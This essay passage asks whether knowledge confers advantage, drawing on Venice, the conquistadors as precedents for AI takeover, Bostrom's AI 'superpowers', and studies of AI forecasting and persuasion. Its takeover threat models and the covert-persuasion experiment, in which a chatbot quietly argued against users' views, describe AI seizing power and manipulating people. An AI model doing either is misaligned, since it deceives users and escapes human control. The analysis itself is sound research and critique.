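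The Ottomans landed in Cyprus in 1570. Spain and the Pope joined Venice in an alliance, and in 1571 their fleets won a major victory over the Ottomans at Lepanto, off Greece. But Cyprus had already fallen, and Venice gave up its claim to the island in 1573. Venice had received an accurate warning, confirmed by several sources, months before the attack, but it lacked enough force to act on it.

Something similar happened with Crete. Alvise Contarini, one of Venice's most experienced diplomats, spent the mid-1640s in Münster as a mediator in the talks to end the Thirty Years' War. Roeck's *The Role of Venice in the War and during the Peace Negotiations* credits him with as many as 800 individual discussions. Reports of an approaching conflict with the Ottomans multiplied from January 1645, and the Ottomans attacked Crete that summer. Contarini tried and failed to get France to promise help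 in a secret article. His skill won Venice praise and a mention in the peace treaty but no ally, and Venice lost Crete too in 1669.

Understanding may have helped more in deciding which wars to avoid. In 1599 the Venetian diplomat Paolo Paruta observed that wars consumed great wealth and at best gained territory for a short time. He argued for neutrality, and Hocquet (2023) says Venice's ambassadors supported that policy with "unparalleled information". But Paruta and Roeck thought neutrality depended on strength. Shortly before the Thirty Years' War, for example, Venice needed a large fleet, including hired English and Dutch ships, to drive the Spanish viceroy of Naples out of the Adriatic.

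Historians also disagree about how far Venice had declined. Laven (2022), in *‘Crisis’, ‘Decline’ and ‘Fall’ of the Serenissima*, argues that the harsh English-language view of the late republic may owe much to a few Venetian historians writing around the time it fell. Venice stayed independent until 1797, and its diplomatic reports may have contributed to that. But Genoa, an old rival with fewer permanent embassies, also remained a republic until that year.

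## What do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show?

Venice knew a great deal about a stronger neighbour and still lost Cyprus and Crete to it. In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish and Portuguese forces that knew little about the places they attacked brought down two empires and seized some of the richest ports in Asia. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 AI Impacts essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* treats these conquests as evidence that modest advantages in technology and skill can overcome an enormous disadvantage in resources. If he is right, the conquests are among the best evidence for the strong form of the theory.

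### Three campaigns

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519, against the wishes of the governor of Cuba. According to AI Impacts, he had about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Mexica, often called the Aztecs, were the strongest power in the region, and their island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés fought Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Mexica, and then allied with it. He entered Tenochtitlan in November and soon took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage.

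The governor then sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés surprised Narváez on the coast and recruited most of his men, but in the summer of 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of the capital, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, and the city fell on 13 August. Even four years later, the Spaniards and their allies were far from fully controlling the region, according to *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (Huber and Schwaller, 2025).

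In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman writes that Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 167 men and no native allies. In the town of Cajamarca, he ambushed an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor, Atahualpa. He extorted a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, then executed Atahualpa in 1533. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards in Cuzco held out for a year against an army of more than 100,000. Inca resistance continued until 1572.

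Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, wanted ports from which Portugal could control the Indian Ocean's trade. He took Goa in 1510, Melaka in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515 (de Jesus, 2021, *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*). He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, by Kokotajlo's estimate, as well as local allies. Portugal kept Goa until 1961.

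### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, saw the conquistadors as counterexamples to the view that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. Three men from the same part of Europe had won against huge odds within a few decades, so he doubted that luck or individual genius could explain their success.

Kokotajlo accepted that technology mattered but thought it could not be the whole explanation. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guessed that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning. The conquistadors knew how to win allies, when they could break their word, and which outrages people would tolerate.

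Kokotajlo attributed this cunning to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent decades building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. He concluded that an AI might need to be only as far ahead of its enemies as the conquistadors were of theirs. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, but he suggested that greater intelligence might substitute for it.

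Kokotajlo began the essay by saying "I am not a historian", and later said he had relied on Wikipedia. He had not heard of Albuquerque until the morning he predicted that there must be a third case like the other two and went looking for one. His prediction was correct, but a search for successful conquerors misses those who failed.

After readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He then read three long history books, withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

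In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk based on the essay, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror doesn't have to defeat all his rivals at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. If an army of 500 doubles eight times, for example, it reaches 128,000, which is within the range of estimates for Cortés's final army. This plausibly explains how a small force can win a large country, but it also means that the army that took Tenochtitlan was not small.

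### Did Cortés understand the Mexica better than they understood him?

The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov had made a stronger claim about understanding in *The Conquest of America*, published in French in 1982. He argued that Cortés won largely because he was better at reading and using signs. He thought the Spaniards were skilled at communicating with other people, while the Mexica were skilled at communicating with the gods and the natural world. Cortés looked for interpreters and information early on, and staged displays of horses and guns to frighten Moctezuma's envoys. Moctezuma also had messengers and spies, but in Todorov's account he looked to priests and omens to interpret their reports.

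The disagreement is centuries old. In *The Morality of Conquest*, Todorov writes that the essayist Montaigne thought the Spaniards would have had no chance without surprise, tricks, horses, metal and guns. Montesquieu, writing in the eighteenth century, gave more weight to psychology. He pointed out that the Romans were astonished when they first faced elephants but did not lose heart. He imagined that Mexico would have survived if a Descartes had arrived a century before Cortés to teach people about natural causes. Todorov called both the Spaniards' technological superiority and their "more rapid psychological adaptation" incontestable.

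Inga Clendinnen, a historian of the Aztecs, argued in a 1991 article, "Fierce and Unnatural Cruelty", that the story of Moctezuma's paralysis came from accounts written decades later by people who had no way of knowing what he had been thinking. She also thought Cortés understood much less than he claimed. During the siege he expected the Mexica to surrender once their position was hopeless, as a European city might have done. They refused, and he destroyed the city he had hoped to take intact.

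Mexica warriors wanted to take prisoners for sacrifice, although killing them on the spot would have been quicker. Brading's *The Hunger of the Gods* describes the Spaniards watching the Mexica drag captured comrades up the temple steps. Cortés himself escaped at least once when warriors tried to take him alive. This practice put the Mexica at a disadvantage because their customs suited a different kind of war, but it doesn't show that Cortés had understood those customs and planned around them.

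#### Whose account is it?

Much of the evidence for Cortés's brilliance comes from Cortés himself. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, explains that Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's secretary and chaplain, drew crucial material for an admiring history from Cortés's letters to the king. Gómara had never been to the Americas. He was among the first to claim in print that the Mexicans took the Spaniards for gods, as Camilla Townsend notes in *Burying the White Gods* (2003).

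Cortés also reported that Moctezuma had submitted to the Spanish king, which conveniently made any later resistance count as rebellion. Miguel Pastrana Flores, in the volume edited by Huber and Schwaller, argues that such a submission made no sense in Nahua politics (the Mexica and Tlaxcalans were both Nahua peoples). *The Conquest of Mexico*, in the London Review of Books, raises the possibility that Cortés mistook courtesy for subservience, or that the interpreters erred.

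Matthew Restall, a historian who has spent much of his career attacking legends about the conquest, reverses the usual roles in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). He suggests that Moctezuma deliberately drew the Spaniards in to add them to his collection of animals and extraordinary people. A 2019 article in *Letras Libres* calls this idea inventive but odd. Both Restall's idea and Todorov's theory are hard to test because there is no known record of what Moctezuma thought at the time. The surviving Indigenous texts about the conquest were all written afterward, by authors living under Spanish rule.

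### Which explanations fit all three conquests?

The three campaigns took place under different conditions, so comparing them provides a rough test of each explanation. Todorov would object to testing the explanations separately. He criticized Montaigne for imagining the Spaniards without guns or the Mexica with them, as if weapons had nothing to do with the rest of a society.

| Possible cause | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
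|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Before the final siege | Before Pizarro arrived | Little or none |
| Local allies | Almost the whole final army | None at Cajamarca, many later | Important |
| Civil war | No, but many hostile neighbours and subjects | Just ended | No |
| Better weapons on land | Large advantage | Large advantage | Smaller, and soon shrinking |
| Ships | Boats on the lake | Transport | Main advantage |

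#### Disease

In *Born to die*, the historian Cook (1998) argues that the conquest of the Americas was due to disease rather than military force. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases that were common in Europe. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, made a similar objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay.

Kokotajlo replied that if a small force can normally conquer a region 10,000 times its size, then even an epidemic that removed 90 per cent of the region's strength would leave a force able to conquer a region 1,000 times its size, which would still be remarkable. Barnett answered that an epidemic can do more than shrink a state. It can also kill commanders, leave survivors too ill to work or fight, and destroy people's ability to coordinate.

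The death toll at the time of the conquests was probably well below 90 per cent. Later in the discussion, Barnett gave 40 per cent for the Aztecs and Kokotajlo recalled a figure of about half. Hoffman adds that much of the later population loss came from the conquest itself, because people fled the fighting and the Spaniards forced survivors to work away from their families.

The timing of smallpox in Mexico supports both sides. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala and captured Moctezuma before the disease reached Tenochtitlan in late 1520, so it cannot explain those successes. But the Mexica had also driven him out before smallpox arrived, and he took the city only after it had killed Moctezuma's successor and left an inexperienced ruler in charge. By then he also had many more allies and a fleet of boats, so nobody can say how much smallpox contributed to his victory. It killed many of his allies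 too, though this let him replace their leaders with men loyal to him.

In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and helped start a war between his sons. Hoffman reports doubts that smallpox could have reached the Incas so early, and a page from the Interamerican Institute argues that the disease was bartonellosis, which is native to the Andes. If that is right, the Spaniards did not bring the epidemic, but they still benefited from it.

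Kokotajlo was therefore right that disease cannot explain everything, but he probably should have kept his caveat for Mexico and Peru, since both empires were in serious trouble when they fell.

#### Allies and civil war

By Kokotajlo's figures, about 99 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan was Indigenous. A reader of his talk, citing Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, attributed this to hostility among Mexico's many peoples, who were already looking for allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting the Mexica, and the Spaniards later rewarded them with a favoured status.

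Kokotajlo counts these alliances as evidence of Spanish diplomatic skill. Cortés did show skill in winning over the men sent to arrest him and holding a large coalition together after a disastrous defeat. But he did not create the hatred of the Mexica, which might have brought allies to an average commander too. In a country that was content with its rulers, even great skill might not have won him any.

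Pizarro benefited from even better timing. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in the war for the throne. News of the final victory reached Cajamarca on the same day as the Spaniards, according to the economic historian Fourie in *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?* Atahualpa's strongest armies and best generals were far away. The Spaniards later recruited allies among the people he had defeated and others who resented Inca rule.

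#### Steel and horses

Kokotajlo described the Spaniards' technology as better, "but not that much better". The military historian Bret Devereaux, whom a reader quoted in a comment on the essay, disagrees. He puts the armies of the Americas thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, and thinks a Roman legion or Han Chinese army could have had many of the Spaniards' advantages if it had got there. Steel, horses and disciplined formations mattered more than guns.

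The year-long defence of Cuzco supports Devereaux, since by 1536 the Incas were no longer surprised by the Spaniards and vastly outnumbered them. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Mexica nearly wiped them out several times. The expedition could lose, but steel swords and cavalry still gave it a large advantage in open battle.

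Part of the disagreement is about what counts as technology. Hoffman includes training, discipline and supply, and compares leaving them out to judging the effect of computers by the hardware alone. On this definition, Kokotajlo's 500 local warriors would need much more than Spanish equipment to match the Spaniards, but not necessarily more cunning.

### What explains the Portuguese success?

Disease gave the Portuguese no advantage, because the peoples of South Asia had the same immunity. The Portuguese also had no civil war like Peru's to exploit, although Albuquerque did take advantage of local conflicts. His campaigns are therefore the best support for Kokotajlo's claim that a small force can win without an epidemic.

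The clearest advantage was at sea. Portuguese ships could carry heavy guns and fire them from the side, while some Asian merchant ships had no iron nails. De Jesus notes that few Asian states besides China had a comparable navy, so the Portuguese often fought merchants defending themselves.

The political scientist Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak*, says Europeans won control of the seas largely by default, because the great land powers cared little about the sea. De Jesus thinks this is too simple, since some sultans welcomed and looked after merchants. In the article *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the Industrial Revolution, and that they expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powers too strong to fight.

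The Portuguese had much less of an advantage on land. In 1512 Albuquerque tried to recapture a fort near Goa with his ships' guns, but they did too little damage. He won after deploying trained formations of pikemen and gunners, a method he had learned from veterans of the wars in Italy. In 1547 Governor João de Castro chased a retreating Gujarati army inland, but turned back when he realized it was drawing him away from his boats. The Gujaratis would not follow him to the river, since their commander also understood that the Portuguese were strong there.

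Knowing this may have been the most important part of Portuguese understanding. Albuquerque targeted ports, where his ships could help him, and did not try to conquer the large states behind them. Castro also knew that the Sultanate of Bijapur needed horses and sulphur that came through Portuguese trade, and he used that dependence to negotiate peace. But a commander with the same insight could not have taken Hormuz with ordinary merchant ships.

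Portugal's technical lead soon shrank. Chinese forces captured and copied Portuguese guns, and used them to defeat a Portuguese fleet in 1522. In 1546 a Portuguese official complained that smugglers had supplied more than 130 cannon to the kingdoms around Cochin, and two years later another Portuguese wrote home that "the entire world is full of firearms". These rivals adopted the weapons without becoming like the Portuguese in other ways. This also weakens Todorov's objection to considering technology separately. Portugal's ports gave it positions that outlasted its technical lead, though it eventually lost Hormuz and Melaka to other powers.

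### How many expeditions failed?

Kokotajlo wrote that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". Asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. We can learn more from several of the failures than his description suggests.

- **Yucatán.** In 1517, two years before Cortés sailed, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed among the Maya with about 110 men. The Maya killed about half of them in one battle. Francisco de Montejo, who had sailed with Cortés, began his own conquest of Yucatán in 1527, and it took three campaigns and nearly twenty years. The last Maya kingdom, farther south, held out until 1697.
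- **Florida, 1528.** Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, landed with about 400 men and took some 300 of them inland. They lost contact with their ships, ran short of food and tried to escape on homemade boats. Four of them reached Spanish settlements in Mexico eight years later.
- **Florida, 1539.** Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, brought about 600 men and tried seizing local chiefs as hostages. He died by the Mississippi in 1542, and only about half his men reached Mexico.
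- **Aden, 1513.** Albuquerque attacked this port near the entrance to the Red Sea. His scaling ladders broke and he had to withdraw. De Jesus sees the defeat as a sign of how much the Portuguese depended on naval power.

Kokotajlo can fairly reply that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and that both fell. His argument is about what can happen, so it does not require every expedition to succeed. But de Soto had steel, horses, experience of conquest and Pizarro's example, and still failed. In Mexico and Peru a captured ruler could give orders to millions, whereas seizing a chief in Florida gave de Soto no control over the next town. Montesquieu observed that peoples without despotic rulers resisted the Spanish for much longer.

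The outcome at Aden also contradicts Kokotajlo's statement that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. Albuquerque had failed to close the Red Sea, and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515.

The record in the rest of the world was mixed too. Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak* describes North Africa as a black hole for Portuguese and Habsburg men and money, although it was close to home and both powers invested far more there than in Mexico. In 1698 the Omanis captured Portuguese Mombasa, despite its European-style fort.

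### Who understood whom?

#### Local knowledge

The Spaniards started with very little local knowledge. Cortés had reports from two earlier voyages along the coast, but he could not speak to anyone on the mainland until he found Jerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had lived among the Maya for eight years. Aguilar did not know Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, so at first Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a defeated Maya town had given to the Spaniards, translated Nahuatl into Maya, and Aguilar translated the Maya into Spanish. Cortés's allies told him about roads, food and local enmities, so he depended on people who had their own aims and could choose what to tell him.

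The coalition that took Tenochtitlan knew central Mexico extremely well, so the most important complement to Cortés's own skill was access to other people's understanding. Kokotajlo is right that a newcomer can win without knowing much at the start, but the siege is poor evidence that skill can replace local knowledge.

#### Experience of conquest

The Spaniards had a clearer lead in their experience of invading unfamiliar societies. They had spent almost thirty years conquering the Caribbean, and had captured local rulers there before Cortés seized Moctezuma. The Mexica had also built an empire by war, and Atahualpa had just won a large one, but neither had experience of invaders from overseas. In discussing his essay, Kokotajlo narrowed his claim along similar lines, suggesting that the Spaniards had dealt with more cultures and had more practice at first contacts.

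This helps explain what happened at Cajamarca. Atahualpa knew that Pizarro's force was tiny and apparently did not expect it to attack an emperor surrounded by thousands of his own men. Pizarro had at least one recent example that suggested seizing the ruler could work. He predicted better than Atahualpa on the question that mattered most that day, although Atahualpa knew far more about Peru.

#### Learning quickly

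Cortés learned quickly, and so did the peoples the Spanish fought. After the Mexica drove him out along the causeways, Cortés had boats built to control the lake. The Mexica planted stakes in the lake to trap the boats, and fixed captured swords to poles to use against horses. During the rebellion in Peru, the Incas destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and in one battle they flooded a plain to stop the cavalry.

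The Mexica had only about two years to adapt, during which an epidemic struck, and the Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa on the first day, so it is hard to tell whether the Spaniards learned faster or had less to lose while they learned. Cortés survived his worst mistake, in 1520, because Tlaxcala took him in, but Atahualpa had no chance to correct his.

Kokotajlo's comparison assumes that intelligence would do for an AI what experience did for the conquistadors. The conquests cannot test that assumption, because nobody has shown that Cortés or Pizarro was more intelligent than the rulers they defeated. But the conquests do support his more modest point that a newcomer can gain control of a large society by joining one side of an existing conflict, even if the newcomer is not stronger than the whole society.

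The Tlaxcalans took the opposite risk by allying with the newly arrived Spaniards. They were right that the alliance could destroy the Mexica, but Spain later broke its treaties with its allies and asserted its authority over the whole region. Tlaxcala still kept more than most of them did. In 1584 a Tlaxcalan delegation travelled to Spain to see King Philip II, and one of its nobles obtained a coat of arms and other privileges for himself and his city.

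## What changes when machines can produce understanding at scale?

The conquistadors took almost thirty years to gain their experience of conquest, and it existed only in their heads, so Spain could not copy what Cortés knew into another commander. Firms, armies and governments still face the same limits, because experts are scarce, take years to train, and struggle to pass on what they know to decision-makers.

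Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find 87 unusually persuasive people for the experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They also recruited elite debaters, who had competed for an average of 8.9 years.

Organisations then waste some of this expertise. If a report passes through three managers and each keeps 70 per cent of what matters, about a third reaches the top (0.7³ = 0.34). *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) adds that hierarchy and office politics bias which information gets through.

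AI eases all of these limits. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) points out that delegating analysis to AI could become cheaper than delegating it to people, because software can be copied for free. Training a leading model takes a great deal of time and money, but the developer does it only once, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. Each copy still needs chips to run on, so the supply of chips limits how many can work at once.

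Copies of a model can work in parallel. In the photograph example, a staff that analysed a hundred photographs a day instead of one would cut its lowest error from 8 to 0.8, as long as the mistakes in its readings were independent. Copies can also share notes, so what one learns about a supplier is available to the others within seconds, without three managers summarizing it on the way. But someone has to decide what goes into the notes, and a model can leave out something important, just as a manager can.

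### What does an analysis cost?

Csaszar and colleagues had people and AI models judge which of two new products would raise more money. They paid managers $7.50 for three comparisons, or $2.50 each, before bonuses.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale. A token is about three-quarters of a word. Two product descriptions and the instructions would take roughly 1,500 input tokens, which cost 1.2 cents. The rest of the price depends on how much the model writes while it thinks.

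| | One comparison | All 870 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, writing 2,000 tokens | $0.09 | $80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, writing 10,000 tokens | $0.41 | $358 |
| Managers | $2.50 | $2,175 |

The model is between 6 and 27 times cheaper than the managers, but only if its user trusts the answers. If someone earning $60 an hour spent five minutes checking each comparison, the checking alone would cost $4,350, twice as much as the managers. Forethought similarly argues that delegating to AI would be easier if developers could train it to be reliably truthful, because users would worry less about being deceived. Price matters too, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2.

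Cheap analysis also changes which questions are worth investigating. Suppose one market in 1,000 contains an overlooked opportunity worth $100,000, and it costs $1,000 for a person to study a market. The average study would find $100 of value, so nobody would start looking. Now suppose a model can screen a market for $10, detects nine out of ten real opportunities, and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other markets. Screening 10,000 markets costs $100,000 and produces about 109 candidates, of which 9 are real. Having people study all 109 costs another $109,000. The 9 real opportunities are worth $900,000, so the search makes a profit of about $691,000, even though more than 90 per cent of the candidates are false alarms.

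### Why does breadth matter?

Forethought argues that breadth of knowledge matters more for understanding the world than for building technology, which is typically more specialized. Forecasting and geopolitical strategy often require combining messy evidence from many fields. For example, a ferry captain who knows the river but not the dredging budget cannot forecast the channel's future. An AI system could study both the sandbanks and the council's accounts and combine what it learned.

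A broad system can also reuse its methods. If it learns to predict silting from satellite images of one river, it can try the same method on every other river with a port. Its owner can then choose where to compete, as Albuquerque did with ports, and concentrate where rivals' forecasts are worst. The owner would still need a boat, a berth and a licence in each new port, so broad understanding is worth most to an owner who can also use money or authority in many places.

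### Can one cognitive strength lead to others?

Bostrom took this idea much further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six strategically important tasks and said that a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has a "superpower".

| Superpower | What it involves | What a system could gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Greater ability of every kind |
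| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers and the support of organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing new technologies | Weapons and surveillance |
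| Economic productivity | Doing valuable intellectual work | Money for influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom argued that a system with some of these superpowers could use them to gain the rest. The most direct route is intelligence amplification, since a system that can improve itself can become better at the other five tasks. But a system that is good only at strategy might devise a plan that leads human researchers to improve it, and one that can earn money might buy more computing power.

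On this view, a lead in one field can become a lead in all of them. But each step must meet the four conditions again. For example, a system that earns money still needs someone willing to sell it chips, and rivals may be buying chips too. Bostrom's argument is also about systems that greatly excel at a task, so evidence that AI is slightly better than people at something does not show that it has a superpower.

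### Does a capable agent have to understand its world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an AI agent must have a model of its environment, not just good habits, if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps.

Their proof makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. For any goal made up of at most n smaller goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can see what the agent does when given different goals can then estimate the probability P that a particular action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

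√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot has a lever that opens a door 70 per cent of the time. An observer who does not know this figure lets the robot choose between two goals for 100 pulls of the lever, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot picks "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It switches at about 70, so the observer can work out the probability by varying k and watching the robot's choices, regardless of how the robot works internally.

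If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 50 and 0.03 when n is 500. But if P is 0.01 and n is 50, the error could be as large as 0.02, twice P. So a capable agent can still be badly wrong about rare events, which may matter a great deal in strategy.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model.

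The result does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step, because they need no such model. It also does not prove that an agent uses its model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. The extension still requires the rules of the environment to stay fixed, which may not hold when rivals can change their behaviour.

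The theorem supports the argument about breadth because, as Richens and colleagues note, an accurate model of an environment can in principle guide action towards any well-defined goal in it, including goals the agent never trained for.

### Can AI pick winning ventures?

Csaszar and colleagues tested foresight in a business setting, using 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each had a funding goal of at least $10,000 and had launched after the models finished training, so the results could not have been in the training data. The predictions were made from 31 October to 2 November 2025, and the researchers put them in a public archive before the results were known.

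An AI model first turned each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the amount raised so far. Twenty language models then compared every project with each of the other 29 and predicted which would raise more money. Each model judged every pair once in each order, making 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won.

A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, without using any technology.

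A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect prediction of the order, and 0 is what guessing would produce on average.

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

(Elsewhere the paper puts the best investor at roughly 60 per cent of pairs, but 67 fits the correlation better.)

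With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063). The best of twenty models also has an advantage over the best of three investors because there were more models to choose from. But 19 of the models averaged 0.51, still above the best investor. The gap between the best model and the managers was far too large to be explained by chance. In a second set of 26 projects, judged only by the models, the correlations were slightly lower, but the strongest models mostly stayed near the top.

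The managers did much better on a measure closer to what an investor cares about. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful projects, a result about as good as those of many leading models. None of the investors got above 50 per cent. However, this measure depends heavily on a few projects. The largest raised $481,926, about 41 per cent of the top five's total, so a judge who missed it could not score well.

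Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. On a task like this, averaging a human opinion into a good model's forecasts may therefore make them worse.

#### How much does crowdfunding resemble strategy?

The tournament resembles the first stage of many strategic decisions, in which an investor or committee ranks rival proposals from written descriptions. It also meets the standard set out earlier for a fair test, because the predictions were recorded before the outcome.

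The Kickstarter study does not cover the later stages of turning understanding into advantage. No competitor responded to the predictions, the results arrived within weeks, and the judges did not have to make any of the products succeed. The outcome measured was money raised, not profit. The judges were also given the options and the facts, whereas executives often have to work out what their options are. Csaszar and colleagues compare the setting to a fruit fly, a simple organism that is convenient to study, and say that strategy has not yet had its equivalent of a computer beating the world chess champion.

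If every investor used the same model, it would give none of them an advantage. Csaszar and colleagues expect advantage to come instead from complements such as private data, better questions and faster action.

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues that AI can learn high-level strategic judgement, and that most executives owe their jobs to many skills besides strategy. But its rough guess is that a 20 per cent improvement in an organisation's overall strategy might raise profits by only 0.5 per cent, because profits also depend heavily on execution and existing advantages.

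### Has AI caught up with the best human forecasters?

Forecasting world events is a harder test than crowdfunding. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between AI bots and a team of ten professional human forecasters. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Chance could easily produce a gap that small between equally skilled teams (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. However, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot in the summer round.

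ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on newer questions.

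Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this comparison, though the firm supplies superforecasts to clients and so has an interest in the answer. It says that AI has not equalled its forecasters in a small sample of client work, and that Metaculus's professionals have led "by a large margin" in every round. The second claim does not fit the 2026 results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, withdraws his view from a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

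Some AI forecasters already make money. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Another founder said he was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. These stories don't show how common such profits are, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

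If AI has roughly matched the best forecasters, an organisation that already employs them gains little accuracy on any single question by switching to AI, but it can ask far more questions and update the answers every hour. An organisation that could never hire such forecasters gains much more, because its forecasts also become more accurate.

### Does AI persuade better than people?

Persuasion, which is close to what Bostrom called social manipulation, is one way to turn understanding into action. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI.

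The AI raised agreement by about 12.9 points compared with a neutral chat. Ordinary members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, the 87 tournament winners by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place still did 4.1 points worse than the AI. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

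The AI probably won by supplying more facts more quickly, rather than by understanding its listeners better. It averaged 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The contest was in text, so it is weak evidence about meetings and speeches.

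The listeners had also agreed to take part, whereas in everyday life a persuader first has to get someone to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

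The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

One reason was that the chatbot seldom had a chance to mention basic income. After five weeks, it had done so in conversation with only a third of the first group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the website, but 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. That explains only part of the difference, because even if the whole effect came from the 60 per cent who did see one, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The chatbot's remarks were also brief, because a long argument might have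 revealed its purpose.

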